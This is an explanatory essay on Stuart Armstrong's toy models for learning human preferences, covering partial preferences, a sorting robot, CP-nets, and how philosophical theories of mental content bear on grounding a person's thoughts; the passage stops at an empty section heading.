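This preference arranges the worlds into separate chains, one for each v. Armstrong turned each chain into numbers by spacing its worlds two units apart and centring them on zero, so a chain of four gets −3, −1, 1 and 3. Worlds that the preference doesn't concern get 0.

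One reader objected to the centring. Suppose a person thinks that more social connection is better when everyone has food, water and shelter, and also that someone in extreme poverty is better off in a country with a good safety net. If each thought compares two worlds, the better world in each pair scores 1 and the worse scores −1. Extreme poverty with a safety net then scores higher than a world that meets everyone's basic needs but has little social connection. Armstrong answered that a third preference, ranking extreme poverty below having one's needs met, would correct this. It would, but the comparison is so obvious that many people may never have consciously made it, so the machine would need a way to identify the missing comparison and ask about it.

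Another reader showed that the scores depend on how finely the machine divides up the world. Suppose D is at the top of a chain of four worlds and scores 3, while Z is at the top of a chain of three and scores 2. If the machine splits the worst world in Z's chain into three versions that differ only in the position of one atom, each very slightly better than the last, the chain has five worlds and Z scores 4, more than D. Armstrong replied that every step within a partial preference is supposed to have the same strength, so the machine should treat the very weak preferences about atoms as a separate partial preference with a low weight. This seems right, but the machine then cannot count worlds until it has identified which differences are part of the person's mental model.

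Armstrong abandoned preorders because they allow too many structures. They can branch and merge, and they can loop, as in his example of someone who thinks that Australian cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast. He could still convert all of these into utilities with a procedure that collapses the worlds in a loop into a single point, then chooses utilities that respect the ordering, average two units per step, and minimize the sum of the squared steps. But this procedure is complicated, and people's mental models rarely have such structures.

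### A map from better worlds to worse ones

The definition that Armstrong settled on, in *Toy model piece #4*, starts with a set X of worlds and a map l that sends each of them to another world. The map must be injective, meaning that it never sends two worlds to the same place. The partial preference is then

for all x in X, x is better than l(x).

Armstrong interprets l as the key difference that makes one world worse than the other. For the ice-cream preference, l replaces the ice-cream with a kick in the groin. For "n + 1 people is better than n people", l removes one person. This l can be applied repeatedly, which produces a chain of worlds x, l(x), l(l(x)) and so on.

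Suppose a village has room for three people. Starting with a full village, l leads to two people, then one, then none, where it stops because there is nobody left to remove. The chain has four worlds. If y is n steps below x in a chain of m worlds, Armstrong sets the difference in utility at

U(x) − U(y) = n / (m − 1).

Three people and one person are two steps apart, so the difference is 2 / (4 − 1) = 2/3. If the chain forms a loop, all its worlds get the same utility.

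The foreground and background definition does not work here, even if extended to allow many foreground values. The foreground would be the number of people, and the background the kind of society they live in. An idyllic village can have perhaps a few thousand people, an Earthbound humanity might reach trillions, and a star-spanning civilisation with many uploaded minds might reach 10²⁰. The definition requires every foreground value to combine with every background value, but a village of 10²⁰ people makes no sense. The map l avoids this problem because it only has to remove one person from the world it is given. Near any particular world, there is still a foreground that changes and a background that does not, but no single split works for all worlds.

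Because every chain is normalised to run from 0 to 1, one extra person is worth 1/3 in the village of three and 1/10²⁰ in the star-spanning civilisation. Someone who values each additional person equally would reject that difference. Armstrong says these utilities can't simply be extended to compare different chains, because the result fails when combined with other partial preferences.

One reader asked how l could represent a preference for apples over both bananas and peaches, since it can send the apple world to only one other world. Armstrong would treat this as two partial preferences. Because l is injective, it also can't send two different worlds to the same world. If the worlds record who lives in the village, removing the last resident leads to the same empty village whoever that resident was, so l can include only one of these cases. Another reader pointed out that the definition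 is equivalent to a preorder made up of separate chains and circles. Armstrong agreed, but found the map more intuitive and closer to what people seem to have in mind.

I think he is right in the sense that someone who thinks "one more person would be better" is probably imagining a change to the situation in front of them.

The thought leaves open which villager is missing and whether they died, moved away or were never born. Armstrong's worlds are complete histories of the universe, so each possibility gives a different l, and a machine has to choose among them before it can write the preference down.

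### CP-nets

Another reader directed Armstrong to CP-nets (conditional preference networks), but noted that they do not produce a utility function. In Boutilier and colleagues' version, a person lists the variables they care about and, for each one, the other variables that affect their preferences about it. They then rank each variable's possible values for every combination of values those other variables can take, with all else equal.

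In one example, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with fish soup but red with vegetable soup. These few statements are enough to rank all four dinners:

1. fish soup with white wine
2. fish soup with red wine
3. vegetable soup with red wine
4. vegetable soup with white wine

The wine preferences put the first dinner above the second and the third above the fourth. The second and third both come with red wine, so the soup preference puts the second above the third. In Armstrong's terms, the diner has two opposite partial preferences about wine, and the soup determines which background applies. A CP-net records that dependence explicitly, whereas Armstrong's definitions leave it to the description of Z or X.

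Boutilier and colleagues prove that if the dependencies never form a loop, at least one complete ranking satisfies all the statements. They also show that indifference is a stronger claim than it sounds. Suppose someone says they don't mind whether their jacket is black or white, but they want their shirt to match it. With a black shirt, they prefer the black jacket, so they are not indifferent between the jackets with everything else held constant. If a CP-net records both statements, no ranking can satisfy it. A machine that takes "I don't mind which jacket" literally could make the same mistake.

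Finding the best outcome in a loop-free CP-net is easy, because a program can set each variable in turn to its preferred value. Deciding whether the net ranks one given outcome above another is much harder. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) notes that this problem is NP-hard even without loops, so no known method is fast in every case. Often the net doesn't rank the two outcomes at all. For example, someone may prefer a larger flat to a smaller one and a short commute to a long one, but these two preferences don't determine whether they would accept a longer commute for a larger flat. A machine acting for someone has to make such trade-offs, which is partly why Armstrong wants a utility function. He attaches weights to partial preferences to make the trade-offs possible.

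The largest difference is that the user of a CP-net supplies the variables, already named and with their possible values listed, while Armstrong's machine has to identify them in a person's thinking.

### A robot that sorts eggs and cubes

*Full toy model for preference learning* applies Armstrong's procedure to an imaginary robot in a room with a conveyor belt and four bins. Blue eggs and red cubes, which Armstrong calls bleggs and rubes, appear on the belt and move one square to the right at each time step until they leave the room for good. The robot has a thousand time steps, during which it can move around, pick up one object at a time, and put it down on a neighbouring square or in a bin.

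Armstrong imagines that sloppy training has left the robot with many overlapping internal models instead of a single goal. Each one compares two places where an object could be, with everything else the same. The robot's answers vary in strength when someone rephrases the question, so each preference has an average weight and a standard deviation. These are the average weights:

| Preference | Red cube | Blue egg |
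|---|---|---|
| In its own bin rather than the other kind's bin | 20 | 17 |
| In its own bin rather than on the floor | 12 | 9 |
| On the floor rather than in the other kind's bin | 12 | 9 |
| On the floor rather than on the belt | 2 | none |
| On the belt rather than one step further right | 1 | 1 |

The robot cares less about eggs, so the first four weights are 3 lower for them. That would make the fourth weight negative, which Armstrong doesn't allow, so the robot has no preference between an egg on the floor and an egg on the belt.

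These comparisons and their weights are the internal variables that Armstrong interprets as preferences. He assumes that "red cube", "floor" and the other terms refer to the obvious things in the room, so the toy model mostly illustrates what happens after a machine has solved the grounding problem. He also gives the robot preferences between individual floor tiles, with a weight of 0.001, and expects machine learning to dismiss them as noise. Even that involves a normative assumption, since someone could insist that the robot has a favourite tile.

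One reader thought the procedure took people's answers too literally. People have trouble using a consistent scale when some things matter thousands of times more than others, and often don't realise it. A learner that treats their answers as weights would copy the error, so the reader wanted a model of the person that could also learn about such difficulties from other evidence.

### Combining the robot's preferences

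The robot's weights for cubes are not quite consistent. Moving a cube from the wrong bin to the floor is worth 12, and moving it from the floor to the right bin is worth another 12, but comparing the two bins directly gives 20 instead of the sum, 24.

Armstrong first planned to turn each partial preference into a utility function and add them up. *Toy model piece 5: combining partial preferences* explains why this fails. Suppose someone prefers A to B and C, and prefers B to C, D and E, all with a weight of 1. Each option gains half a point for every option it is preferred to and loses half a point for every option preferred to it. A gets 1 point from two wins, and B also gets 1 point from three wins and a loss, so they tie even though the person prefers A to B. If the person also preferred B to another option, F, with the same weight, B would score higher than A.

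He therefore treats each weight as a target for the difference in utility between two outcomes, and chooses the utilities that miss the targets by as little as possible. Each miss is squared and multiplied by the weight. For the red cubes, let x be the difference between the right bin and the floor. By symmetry, it is also the difference between the floor and the wrong bin. The procedure then minimises

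20(20 − 2x)² + 12(12 − x)² + 12(12 − x)²,

which gives x ≈ 10.46. Putting a cube in the right bin is therefore worth 10.46 and putting it in the wrong bin costs 10.46. For eggs, the figure is 8.60.

The utilities on the belt are stranger. The robot doesn't compare eggs on the belt with eggs anywhere else, so the procedure gives both groups an average utility of 0. As an egg moves along the belt and out of the room, its utility goes 2, 1, 0, −1, −2. An egg at the start of the belt then scores higher than an egg on the floor only because the robot has never compared them. Armstrong says the common-sense utilities would start at 0 and end at −4. The reader found the same flaw in the poverty example.

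The robot also has preferences about its preferences. One, with a weight of 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. The two belt preferences have weights of 2 and 1, so this removes them both, along with the strange numbers. Another, with a weight of 1, is to treat eggs and cubes symmetrically. It lowers each bin weight for cubes by 1 and raises each one for eggs by 1, so the two final figures become about 9.84 and 9.22.

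### Where the reading becomes ambiguous

Preferences can be ambiguous even when every term is clear. Armstrong adds a second robot to the room and asks the first which of them should do the sorting. Before work starts, it says that it doesn't mind. Halfway through, it wants to have achieved at least as much as the other robot, and becomes indifferent again only once it has caught up. Both answers are about the same robots and bins, but they lead to different utility functions. Unless the robot has a preference about which answer should count, the designer has to choose a default.

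Other ambiguities concern what the robot's terms refer to. Armstrong sees three obvious ways to extend the robot's preferences when purple cubes and purple eggs arrive. The robot could ignore purple objects, but then it needs a sharp boundary between a slightly purple red cube and a slightly red purple one. It could treat a purple cube as partly a red cube and scale the reward accordingly. Or it could use the two bins in the middle, one for purple cubes and one for purple eggs. All three agree on every object the robot has sorted so far, so its existing preferences don't determine which one is right.

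A purple icosahedron, a solid with twenty flat faces, is even harder to classify. Its colour is halfway between red and blue, and it is fairly round like an egg but has sharp edges like a cube. Armstrong supposes that the robot associates red cubes first with their colour and then with their sharp edges, perhaps because it has sensitive fingers. Since the colour doesn't decide the case, the robot goes by the edges and classifies the object as closer to a cube. A robot that gave more weight to overall shape might call it an egg, and neither robot would be mistaken about the object.

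Finally, objects that look nothing like eggs or cubes appear on the belt. Some change shape, some are alive, and some glow. The robot can press a button to stop them coming. If it cares only about the bins, it can ignore them, and the button has no value. If it still has its belt preferences, it loses 4.44 whenever a red cube leaves the room and 2 whenever a blue egg does, and the new objects might count too. For an object that is half cube and half egg, the possible loss is 3.22, so a cautious robot might give up as much as 3.22 to press the button. Whether it wants the strange objects gone therefore depends on the belt preferences, which seemed unnecessary when it had only eggs and cubes to sort.

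## Does a thought refer to what it predicts?

Armstrong's toy model takes it for granted that the robot's "red cube" refers to red cubes. For a human brain, something has to establish such links, and in 2018 Armstrong proposed a simple test for them in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*. It concerns an internal variable X, which is a quantity inside the agent, and an external variable x, which is a quantity in the world:

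X is a symbol for x in a set of environments E if and only if knowing X allows one to predict x well within E.

Armstrong thinks that much earlier work was about how symbols could in theory be grounded, when it should have been about whether a particular symbol is well grounded for a particular concept. The definition mentions environments because, when people argue about whether an agent understands x, usually one person describes a situation where X goes with x, and another describes one where it doesn't and concludes that the agent never really understood x. If mistakes are the evidence that an agent doesn't understand, it matters in which environments it makes them, and observers can find that out.

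### Measuring prediction

Armstrong suggests two measures from information theory. Both build on entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy H of one bit. Conditional entropy, as the University of Cambridge's *Language as information notes* define it, is the average amount of information needed to transmit one variable after transmitting the other:

H(x | X) = −Σ p(X, x) log₂ p(x | X),

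where the sum covers every combination of values. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about x:

I(X; x) = H(x) − H(x | X).

X predicts x well if the conditional entropy is low or the mutual information is high.

Armstrong's main example is a greenhouse that starts out empty. The external variable is whether there is a person inside. Opening the door breaks an electric circuit, which sets off an alarm. Suppose intruders come on 50 nights out of 100, always through the door, and nothing else opens it. Without the alarm, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether anyone is inside. The alarm removes all of that uncertainty, so it carries 1 bit of information about intruders.

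Now suppose half the intruders climb through a window. The alarm rings on 25 nights, with an intruder on every one. It is silent on the other 75, with an intruder on 25 of them. Silence therefore leaves a one-in-three chance of an intruder, which is an uncertainty of about 0.92 bits. The conditional entropy is 0.75 × 0.92 ≈ 0.69 bits, and the mutual information is 1 − 0.69 ≈ 0.31 bits. The alarm still shows with certainty whether the door opened. Armstrong concludes that if the alarm's state means anything, the meaning is much closer to "the door opened" than to "there is an intruder".

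Both measures depend on how common intruders are. If an intruder comes on one night in 100, the initial uncertainty is only 0.08 bits. A perfect alarm then has a mutual information of 0.08 bits, which looks poor, and a disconnected alarm has a conditional entropy of 0.08 bits, which looks good. Dividing the mutual information by the initial uncertainty fixes this, because the perfect alarm then scores 1 and the disconnected one scores 0.

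### Detectors that are harder to fool

Armstrong compares the door alarm with four other detectors. A heat camera responds to anything of roughly human size and temperature, so it catches the burglar at the window. But a burglar can spray the lens with paint that blocks infrared, and a bear can set the camera off. A human guard who looks in from time to time is harder to fool, because people are very good at noticing other people. A resourceful person who spends a lot of time and money on the job can add alarms, cameras and crowds of onlookers. A superintelligent robot doing the same job would be even harder to deceive.

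Each of these detectors tracks the presence of intruders across a much larger set of environments than the one before, but a later detector can still fail where an earlier one works. If a burglar paints over the camera lens and then walks in through the door, the alarm detects them but the camera doesn't. Someone disguised as a table might fool the guard but not the camera. Even the robot would fail in some extremely contrived environments, because no computable method succeeds in all of them. In that sense no symbol is perfectly grounded, and Armstrong's criterion makes grounding a matter of degree.

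Armstrong originally used temperature as his example, in reply to Searle's argument that a thermostat has no beliefs about it. In a laboratory, the current in the wire from the thermometer follows the temperature closely. Elsewhere, the thermometer may be in direct sunlight or somebody may have replaced the wire, and the thermostat's variable then follows the current rather than the air temperature. A person in charge of the thermometer would move it into the shade. A clever adversary could fool the person too, but he notes that the person might correct the mistake after learning of the trick, whereas no information would make the thermostat do so. This ability to correct mistakes seems at least as relevant to understanding as the number of environments, and mutual information doesn't measure it.

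The feeling of being hot is a poor predictor of temperature, because fever, anger or coming in from the cold can change it. But the concept of temperature grew out of that feeling. Someone who wishes the room were warmer may well want to feel warmer, whatever the thermometer shows, so a preference learner shouldn't assume that a thought refers to the most scientifically established variable related to it.

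### The web of connotations

A developer who trains an image classifier on pictures of black cats and white dogs may think the classifier has learned to recognise animals, but its output predicts "black" exactly as well as it predicts "cat". Armstrong argues in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* that, within the training environment, there is no fact about which of these the output means. Every cat there is black and every black thing is a cat, so the two labels are synonyms. To separate them, someone would have to show the classifier a white cat or a black dog.

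The features that normally vary together with a concept make up its *web of connotations*. "Black" belongs to the web of "cat" in the training pictures but not in the wider world, where the web includes "has paws", "gives birth to live young" and, a little less firmly, "has fur". The web can change over time. If most cats one day develop in artificial wombs, live birth will drop out of it.

For most people, the connotations of "rich" include having a large bank balance, not worrying about the rent and having more than the neighbours. If the thought predicts all three equally well in someone's normal life, the criterion does not determine which one it refers to. Deciding what the concept should cover when only some of these hold is a separate question. Armstrong also warns that x itself may have no definite meaning in a strange environment. If so, failing to predict it there is not a failure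 of understanding.

### One mind interpreting another

Applying the 2018 criterion requires comparing X with the true value of x, but a machine that reads a person's mind has only its own beliefs about that value. Armstrong's 2020 version therefore describes how one agent, B, interprets the features of another, A. B considers hypotheses about what A has experienced, how A's symbols connect to that experience, and how A reasons. It works out what A would believe under each hypothesis and averages the results, weighted by how likely each hypothesis is.

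For example, the greenhouse's manager might be 90% sure that the guard has looked inside tonight. The manager expects the guard to be 99% confident that there is an intruder if the guard has looked, and 10% confident if not. The manager's overall estimate of the guard's confidence is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.90.

B considers A's feature *perfectly grounded* if B has a feature of its own such that, for every value n and every possible history h of B's experiences,

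Q(f* = n | h) = Q(f = n | h).

Here Q is the probability B assigns, f is B's own feature, and f* is B's interpretation of A's feature. The manager's estimate of the guard's confidence that someone is inside has to equal the manager's own confidence, whatever the manager has experienced. Armstrong considers this far too strong, because B would have to treat A's judgement as always better than its own. The manager would have to defer to the guard even when the manager is standing in the greenhouse and the guard is at home in bed. In practice grounding is *imperfect*. B trusts A's symbol in some circumstances but not in others, and has some idea of what would mislead A.

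The definition concerns B's interpretation of A, so B can be completely wrong about how A's mind works and still find A's symbols well grounded. Armstrong imagines that A feels fear and disgust together only when A is cold. B might treat the combination as a single feature, "cold", and use it to predict the temperature correctly, although A has no such feature. The mistake is harmless if B only wants to know the temperature. But if B is trying to help, it may turn up the heating when A wants to stop feeling afraid and disgusted, and A could want that without wanting to be warmer. Armstrong thinks language limits such misreadings between people, since everyone has to understand a warning about a tiger immediately.

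### If a thought means whatever causes it

The philosopher Fred Dretske developed an influential informational theory of content in 1981. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, give his definition: a state R carries information about a situation S if, under certain background conditions,

P(S | R) = 1, although P(S) < 1.

In one of Dretske's examples, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, as long as only people ring doorbells. If people started making the bells out of nuts, so that squirrels began to ring them too, a ring would no longer indicate that a person was there.

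The requirement of certainty is unrealistic, and it also rules out error. If R represents S only when R guarantees S, then R can never occur when S is false. A cruder theory, that a thought means whatever causes it, also rules out error, a defect Fodor called the *disjunction problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. The paper caused the thought, so on the crude theory the thought means "cat or crumpled paper" and was correct. The same reasoning makes every other mistaken thought correct. A preference learner that used this theory might conclude that crumpled paper would satisfy a person who wants a cat.

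Even when nobody has made a mistake, a thought can be caused by something it isn't about. If Mick talks about his childhood dog, this may remind Scott of his own childhood cat, but Scott's thought is not about Mick's conversation. Wishes are also often caused by something other than what they are about. Most people who wish they were rich are not rich, so being rich can't be what causes their wish.

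Armstrong's criterion requires good prediction, not certainty, so it allows for occasional errors. Suppose that over 100 nights a person enters the greenhouse on 50, a bear on 10, and nothing on 40. If the heat camera responds to every person and to two of the bears, it carries about 0.88 bits about "person" and 0.66 bits about "person or bear". It seems reasonable to say that the camera represents people and was wrong twice. If it responds to all ten bears, it carries about 0.61 bits about "person" and 0.97 bits about "person or bear". By Armstrong's reasoning about the door alarm, its state now means something closer to "person or bear", so it made no mistakes. The criterion can therefore classify rare errors as errors, but it treats reliable ones as part of the meaning.

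Armstrong answers by tracking the environments. The camera's state is a good symbol for people where there are no bears, and a worse one where there are. This is accurate, but it doesn't determine whether the camera was wrong about a particular bear. To decide that, someone has to treat the bear-free environments as the ones that give the state its meaning. Dretske did something similar by distinguishing a learning period, when misrepresentation is impossible, from the time afterwards. Artiga and Sebastián object that the same difficulties seem to reappear within the learning period. A child learning the word "dog" may well apply it to a fox.

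An agent can be wrong most of the time even in the environments it normally lives in, which are an obvious choice for measuring what its thoughts predict. Drone-flies are harmless insects that have evolved to look like honeybees, so predators avoid them. Artiga and Sebastián suppose that 60% of these insects are drone-flies and 40% are bees, and that a predator's "bee" state responds to 60% of each kind it meets. Only 40% of the occurrences of the state are then due to bees, so the state predicts drone-flies better. Yet the predator's avoidance makes sense only if the state means something like "bee" or "dangerous animal". Artiga and Sebastián also object that a statistical theory makes content depend on how common each insect is, which implies that killing some bees could change the content of a predator's mind.

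Human fears can work the same way. A nervous person may think "burglar" at every noise downstairs, although the noise is nearly always the cat. The thought predicts the cat far better than it predicts burglars, but it is still about burglars, and getting rid of the cat would not keep them out.

### The chain between the thought and the world

A person in the greenhouse affects the heat camera only through the heat that reaches its lens, so the camera can't carry more information about the person than about that heat, and it usually carries less. Similarly, a guard who relies on sight can't know more about an intruder than the light reaching the guard's eyes reveals. If a thought refers to whatever it predicts best, it seems to refer to events in the eye or the brain. Philosophers call this the *distality problem*. It matters for preference learning because a machine that mistakenly interpreted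 the guard's thoughts this way could satisfy the guard's wish for an empty greenhouse by playing the guard a video of one.

More recent statistical theories replace certainty with comparisons. On the psychologist Marius Usher's theory, R represents S if two conditions hold:

- P(R | S) is greater than P(R | S′) for any other thing S′ in the world.
- P(S | R) is greater than P(S | R′) for any other internal state R′.

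A state that responds mainly to dogs can then represent dogs even if a wolf or a fat cat sometimes triggers it. The condition on internal states prevents a state that responds to all mammals from representing dogs. But Sebastián and Artiga argue in *Information and Metacognition* that the theory still doesn't trace the causal chain back far enough. When someone sees a red object moving, one part of the brain registers the motion and signals another part, which represents the moving red object. If the first part registers motion by mistake, the second will usually make the same mistake. So the later state depends on the earlier brain state at least as closely as on the object.

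Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, tested whether any such theory could solve both problems. They examined eight simple theories that fix content by probabilities among causes and their effects, along with 240 combinations of them. Some of these theories leave room for error, and others can pick out the intruder instead of the light, but none does both. A version based on mutual information also fails on distality. They found one measure, built from squared probabilities, that passes both tests. However, they see no good reason to square the probabilities, and the measure fails a slightly stricter version of the disjunction test.

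Armstrong's criterion avoids direct refutation because it allows a symbol to have more than one referent, so the guard's thought can be a symbol for both the intruder and the light. Armstrong's emphasis on environments also helps to separate the two. The guard might see the intruder, hear them, or learn about them from a colleague, and the intruder is present in all these cases while no single pattern of light is. Dretske made a similar argument in 1986. He suggested that if a creature can keep learning new ways to detect something, there is no fixed list of intermediate signals for its state to represent. Barry Loewer replied that learning ends at death, so the list is eventually complete. As Roche and Sober point out, the intruder may be a better candidate than each individual signal but not better than "one or other of these signals". This is a valid objection to a purely statistical theory.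 But "intruder" is a much simpler variable than a list of every sight, sound and message that could reveal one, so an interpreter who prefers simple variables would choose it.

How people use a thought is also evidence of what it refers to. A guard who thinks there is an intruder runs to the greenhouse, which would be a strange response to a thought about light. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how researchers use similar evidence to interpret a neural network, by altering a unit's activity and watching what else changes, especially the output. The paper also notes a widespread belief that neither information nor use can provide a complete theory of content, and that theories based on use often leave much undetermined.

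### What the thought is for

*Teleosemantics* also uses biological function to explain what a thought refers to. A trait's function is usually taken to be the effect that led natural selection to favour it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors to survive, so only pumping is the heart's function. A heart that can't pump still has that function but fails to perform it. If mental states have functions too, they can also fail to perform them, and this makes error possible. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) presents teleosemantics as a way to distinguish the relations that fix content from accidental correlations.

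In Ruth Millikan's version, what a representation means depends on what had to be true for its use to help whatever uses it. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail and other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash means danger. It can mean this even if most splashes are false alarms, as long as the warning was right often enough to be useful. The predator's state means "bee" for the same reason, however many drone-flies there are. Teleosemantics handles such cases better than a purely statistical theory does.

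It is less useful for choosing between different descriptions of the same history. A frog flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, and usually gets a meal. Millikan thinks the frog's visual state represents food, since only food benefited its ancestors. Karen Neander thinks it represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's eyes can't detect nutrients and so can't have been selected for responding to them. If the frog snaps at a small, dark, moving thing that isn't food, it has made a mistake according to Millikan but not according to Neander.

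The choice between these versions matters for preference learning. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu, some of which acquire a mutation that lets them detect red. They enjoy the sight and climb a hill every morning to see more of it. This keeps them away from predators called snorfs, which hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on Millikan's theory, the state that red produces in a kimu means that there are fewer snorfs in that direction. Millikan accepts this result. Pietroski objects that the kimu would eagerly join the snorfs if someone planted a red flag among them, and that kimu might not even recognise a snorf.

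A machine that followed Millikan's theory would keep snorfs away from the kimu but would have no reason to leave the kimu anything red. Under Neander's theory, the state represents red, which seems a better basis for working out what a kimu wants. A machine that followed Neander might still protect the kimu from snorfs, but it would need another reason to.

According to David Papineau's theory, a desire is for the effect that led natural selection to favour it. But people can want sex without wanting babies, even if babies are the reason the desire evolved. A preference learner based on this theory would sometimes give people what benefited their ancestors instead of what they want.

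Neander's theory avoids this mistake, but it covers only perception. Evolution did not give anyone a concept of a bank balance, so that concept would have to get its function from learning or be built from simpler concepts, and there is no agreed account of either. Basing content on history is also awkward for a machine that reads brains. *The Concept of Representation in ML* asks whether a system with the right internal organisation but the wrong history could represent anything. An exact copy of a person, assembled a minute ago, would report all the same wishes, but on a strict evolutionary theory those wishes would not be about anything, and no brain scan could reveal the difference.

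Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that theories that base content on past evolution or learning have trouble giving thoughts definite contents while also allowing them to be mistaken. He proposes a forward-looking theory instead, designed to fit the view that the brain continually predicts its own input. This approach seems promising for preference learning because a machine can observe how people correct themselves. When the householder goes downstairs and finds the cat, they stop thinking "burglar", which is good evidence that the thought was about burglars, even if there has never been one in the house.

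### Whether variables assume the answer

One commenter on Armstrong's 2018 post objected that it doesn't solve the grounding problem, because it starts with variables. A person understands a cup by using it long before learning the word, which then attaches to a meaning the person already has. On this view, grounding has already happened by the time there is a variable to compare with the world. Another commenter complained that Armstrong had assumed an ontology without justification.

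In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) develops a more general form of this objection. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age without representing it to the tree, and a system can likewise have high mutual information with something in its environment without representing it. In Wu's sense, a state represents something only if the state is directed at that thing, the system uses the state in a way that depends on what it is about, and the state can be wrong by the system's own standards. Wu argues that the main theories of mind, including teleosemantics, explain such states only by assuming a system already organised to have them. Dretske's learning period, for instance, requires a learner that can already acquire the function of responding to a signal.

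This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain how representation began. It matters less for preference learning, because people already have thoughts about the world and the machine only has to infer what those thoughts are about. Wu also distinguishes how a system first comes to represent anything from what a given representation is about, and Armstrong's criterion is an attempt to answer the second question.

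The complaint about ontology is harder to dismiss, because a machine needs candidates for both X and x before it can measure anything, and asking the person will not always supply them. Millikan, in *How We Make Our Ideas Clear*, argues that thinkers can't tell by reflection alone whether a thought refers to anything, or to only one thing. They also can't check by comparing the thought with its object, since they would need another grounded thought about the object. In Millikan's example, someone who has known a Dr Peters for some time unknowingly meets his identical twin, also called Dr Peters, and from then on has a single thought that covers both people.

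Suppose someone in this position wants Dr Peters to think well of them. The thought poorly predicts which brother is present if the machine's model of the world lists the brothers separately, but it predicts the entry for "a Dr Peters" well if the model has only that single entry. The statistics are the same in both cases, so whether the thought counts as well grounded depends on which external variables the machine started with.

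## What picks out one referent among the many that fit?

Armstrong's criterion tests whether an internal variable X predicts an external variable x, but someone has to choose both variables first. In a short follow-up to his 2018 post, he found that either choice can go wrong. An interpreter can invent an external variable to match almost any brain state perfectly. For many external variables, a clever enough interpreter can also compute something from the brain that predicts the variable better than the person's own idea of it does.

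### The waterfall

Let X be the guard's belief, on looking into the greenhouse, that an intruder is inside, and suppose there is a waterfall nearby. Each night, an interpreter records the exact state of the water and whether the guard believed there was an intruder. The interpreter then defines x as "the waterfall is in one of the states that occurred when the guard believed there was an intruder". This x matches X on every recorded night. "There is an intruder" scores lower because the guard is sometimes wrong.

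Armstrong adapted this from an argument by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. It works with any system that has enough different states, provided the interpreter can make definitions as long as they like. After 100 nights, the definition is a list of waterfall states that the interpreter could only have sorted by already knowing what the guard believed. The list is what statisticians call overfitted, so it gives no useful prediction for night 101, when the water will be in a new state.

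Armstrong's first remedy is to penalise complicated definitions. "There is a person in the greenhouse" stays the same length however many nights the interpreter observes, while the list of waterfall states keeps growing, so even a rough penalty will eventually exclude the waterfall.

A subtler candidate is harder to exclude this way. Suppose x includes intruders the guard can see, mannequins, and nights when a gas makes the guard hallucinate, but excludes intruders disguised as tables. This definition is not especially long, and an interpreter who accepted it would conclude that the guard is never wrong. Armstrong therefore also requires x to make sense on its own, without any direct or indirect knowledge of X. Nobody would group mannequins with intruders, yet exclude intruders disguised as tables, without having the guard's weaknesses in mind. He allows for some borderline cases. If someone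 is estimating whether there is a swan nearby, the interpreter may want to compare the estimate with both "swan" and "white swan" to find out whether the person counts black swans.

Both remedies depend on the concepts the interpreter starts with, because a definition that is short in one vocabulary may be long in another. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong says that "Thor is angry" is a much more complex explanation than electromagnetism, but seems simple to people because they already have the mental machinery for understanding anger. "Rude" is a single word for us but might take thousands of pages to define in terms of particles. A machine that penalised long definitions in its own vocabulary could reject the right referent as too complex.

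### A better thermometer than the person has

The internal variable causes the opposite problem. A superintelligent AI with access to everything a person senses could work out the temperature of the room from the feeling in their skin, the condensation on the window, and what everyone else is wearing. This estimate formally counts as an internal variable because it is a function of the person's internal state, and it predicts the temperature far better than the person's feeling of being hot. Armstrong thinks this would probably be true even if the AI could use only the person's short-term memory or conscious states. But the AI is doing the calculation, and the person may never have had a concept that corresponds to the result.

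So the interpreter has to find X another way. It can look for named variables in a program, or ask a person "are you feeling hot?" and see which parts of the brain respond to the question and which produce the answer. The answer is one piece of evidence, which the interpreter should combine with everything else that it and the person know about feeling hot. Armstrong doesn't want to define the feeling as whatever makes someone say yes.

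Sometimes it is unclear whether a variable belongs to the person. Someone who trains to estimate temperatures develops an accurate internal estimate that is clearly their own, and an observer can check it by asking them to write it down. An untrained person's guess will probably also be a little more accurate than their raw feeling, since they can allow for a fever, but they may have constructed the estimate only to answer the question. Or someone might have an accurate gut instinct about who is trustworthy but hardly use it in their conscious judgements. If they want to hire someone trustworthy, they may choose a different candidate by instinct than by conscious judgement. Their instinct correlates better with trustworthiness, but that doesn't make it the concept they were using.

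A weak correlation can also mislead. Armstrong describes a meteorologist who can work out a room's true temperature in many confusing conditions. The next day the meteorologist is off duty and offers only a vague impression, which is a poor guide to the temperature even though the meteorologist understands temperature as well as before.

### Checking a match without maximising it

Armstrong concludes that correlation is suitable for investigating a match but not for optimising one. Once someone has defined X and x by other means, correlation can show that a trained person's guess is a fairly good estimate of temperature, or that the feeling that someone else is in the room is a very good sign of an intruder. These results are informative because they could have turned out differently. If the interpreter adjusts x to improve the match, it ends up with the waterfall. If it adjusts X, it ends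 up with the AI's own thermometer.

This is awkward for machine learning, which usually searches for whatever scores best. Engineers often guard against overfitting by testing a model on data that wasn't used to build it. The waterfall would fail that test on the first new night, but the AI's thermometer would pass because it would keep predicting the temperature very well. Engineers therefore need separate evidence that the person uses the concept.

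### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

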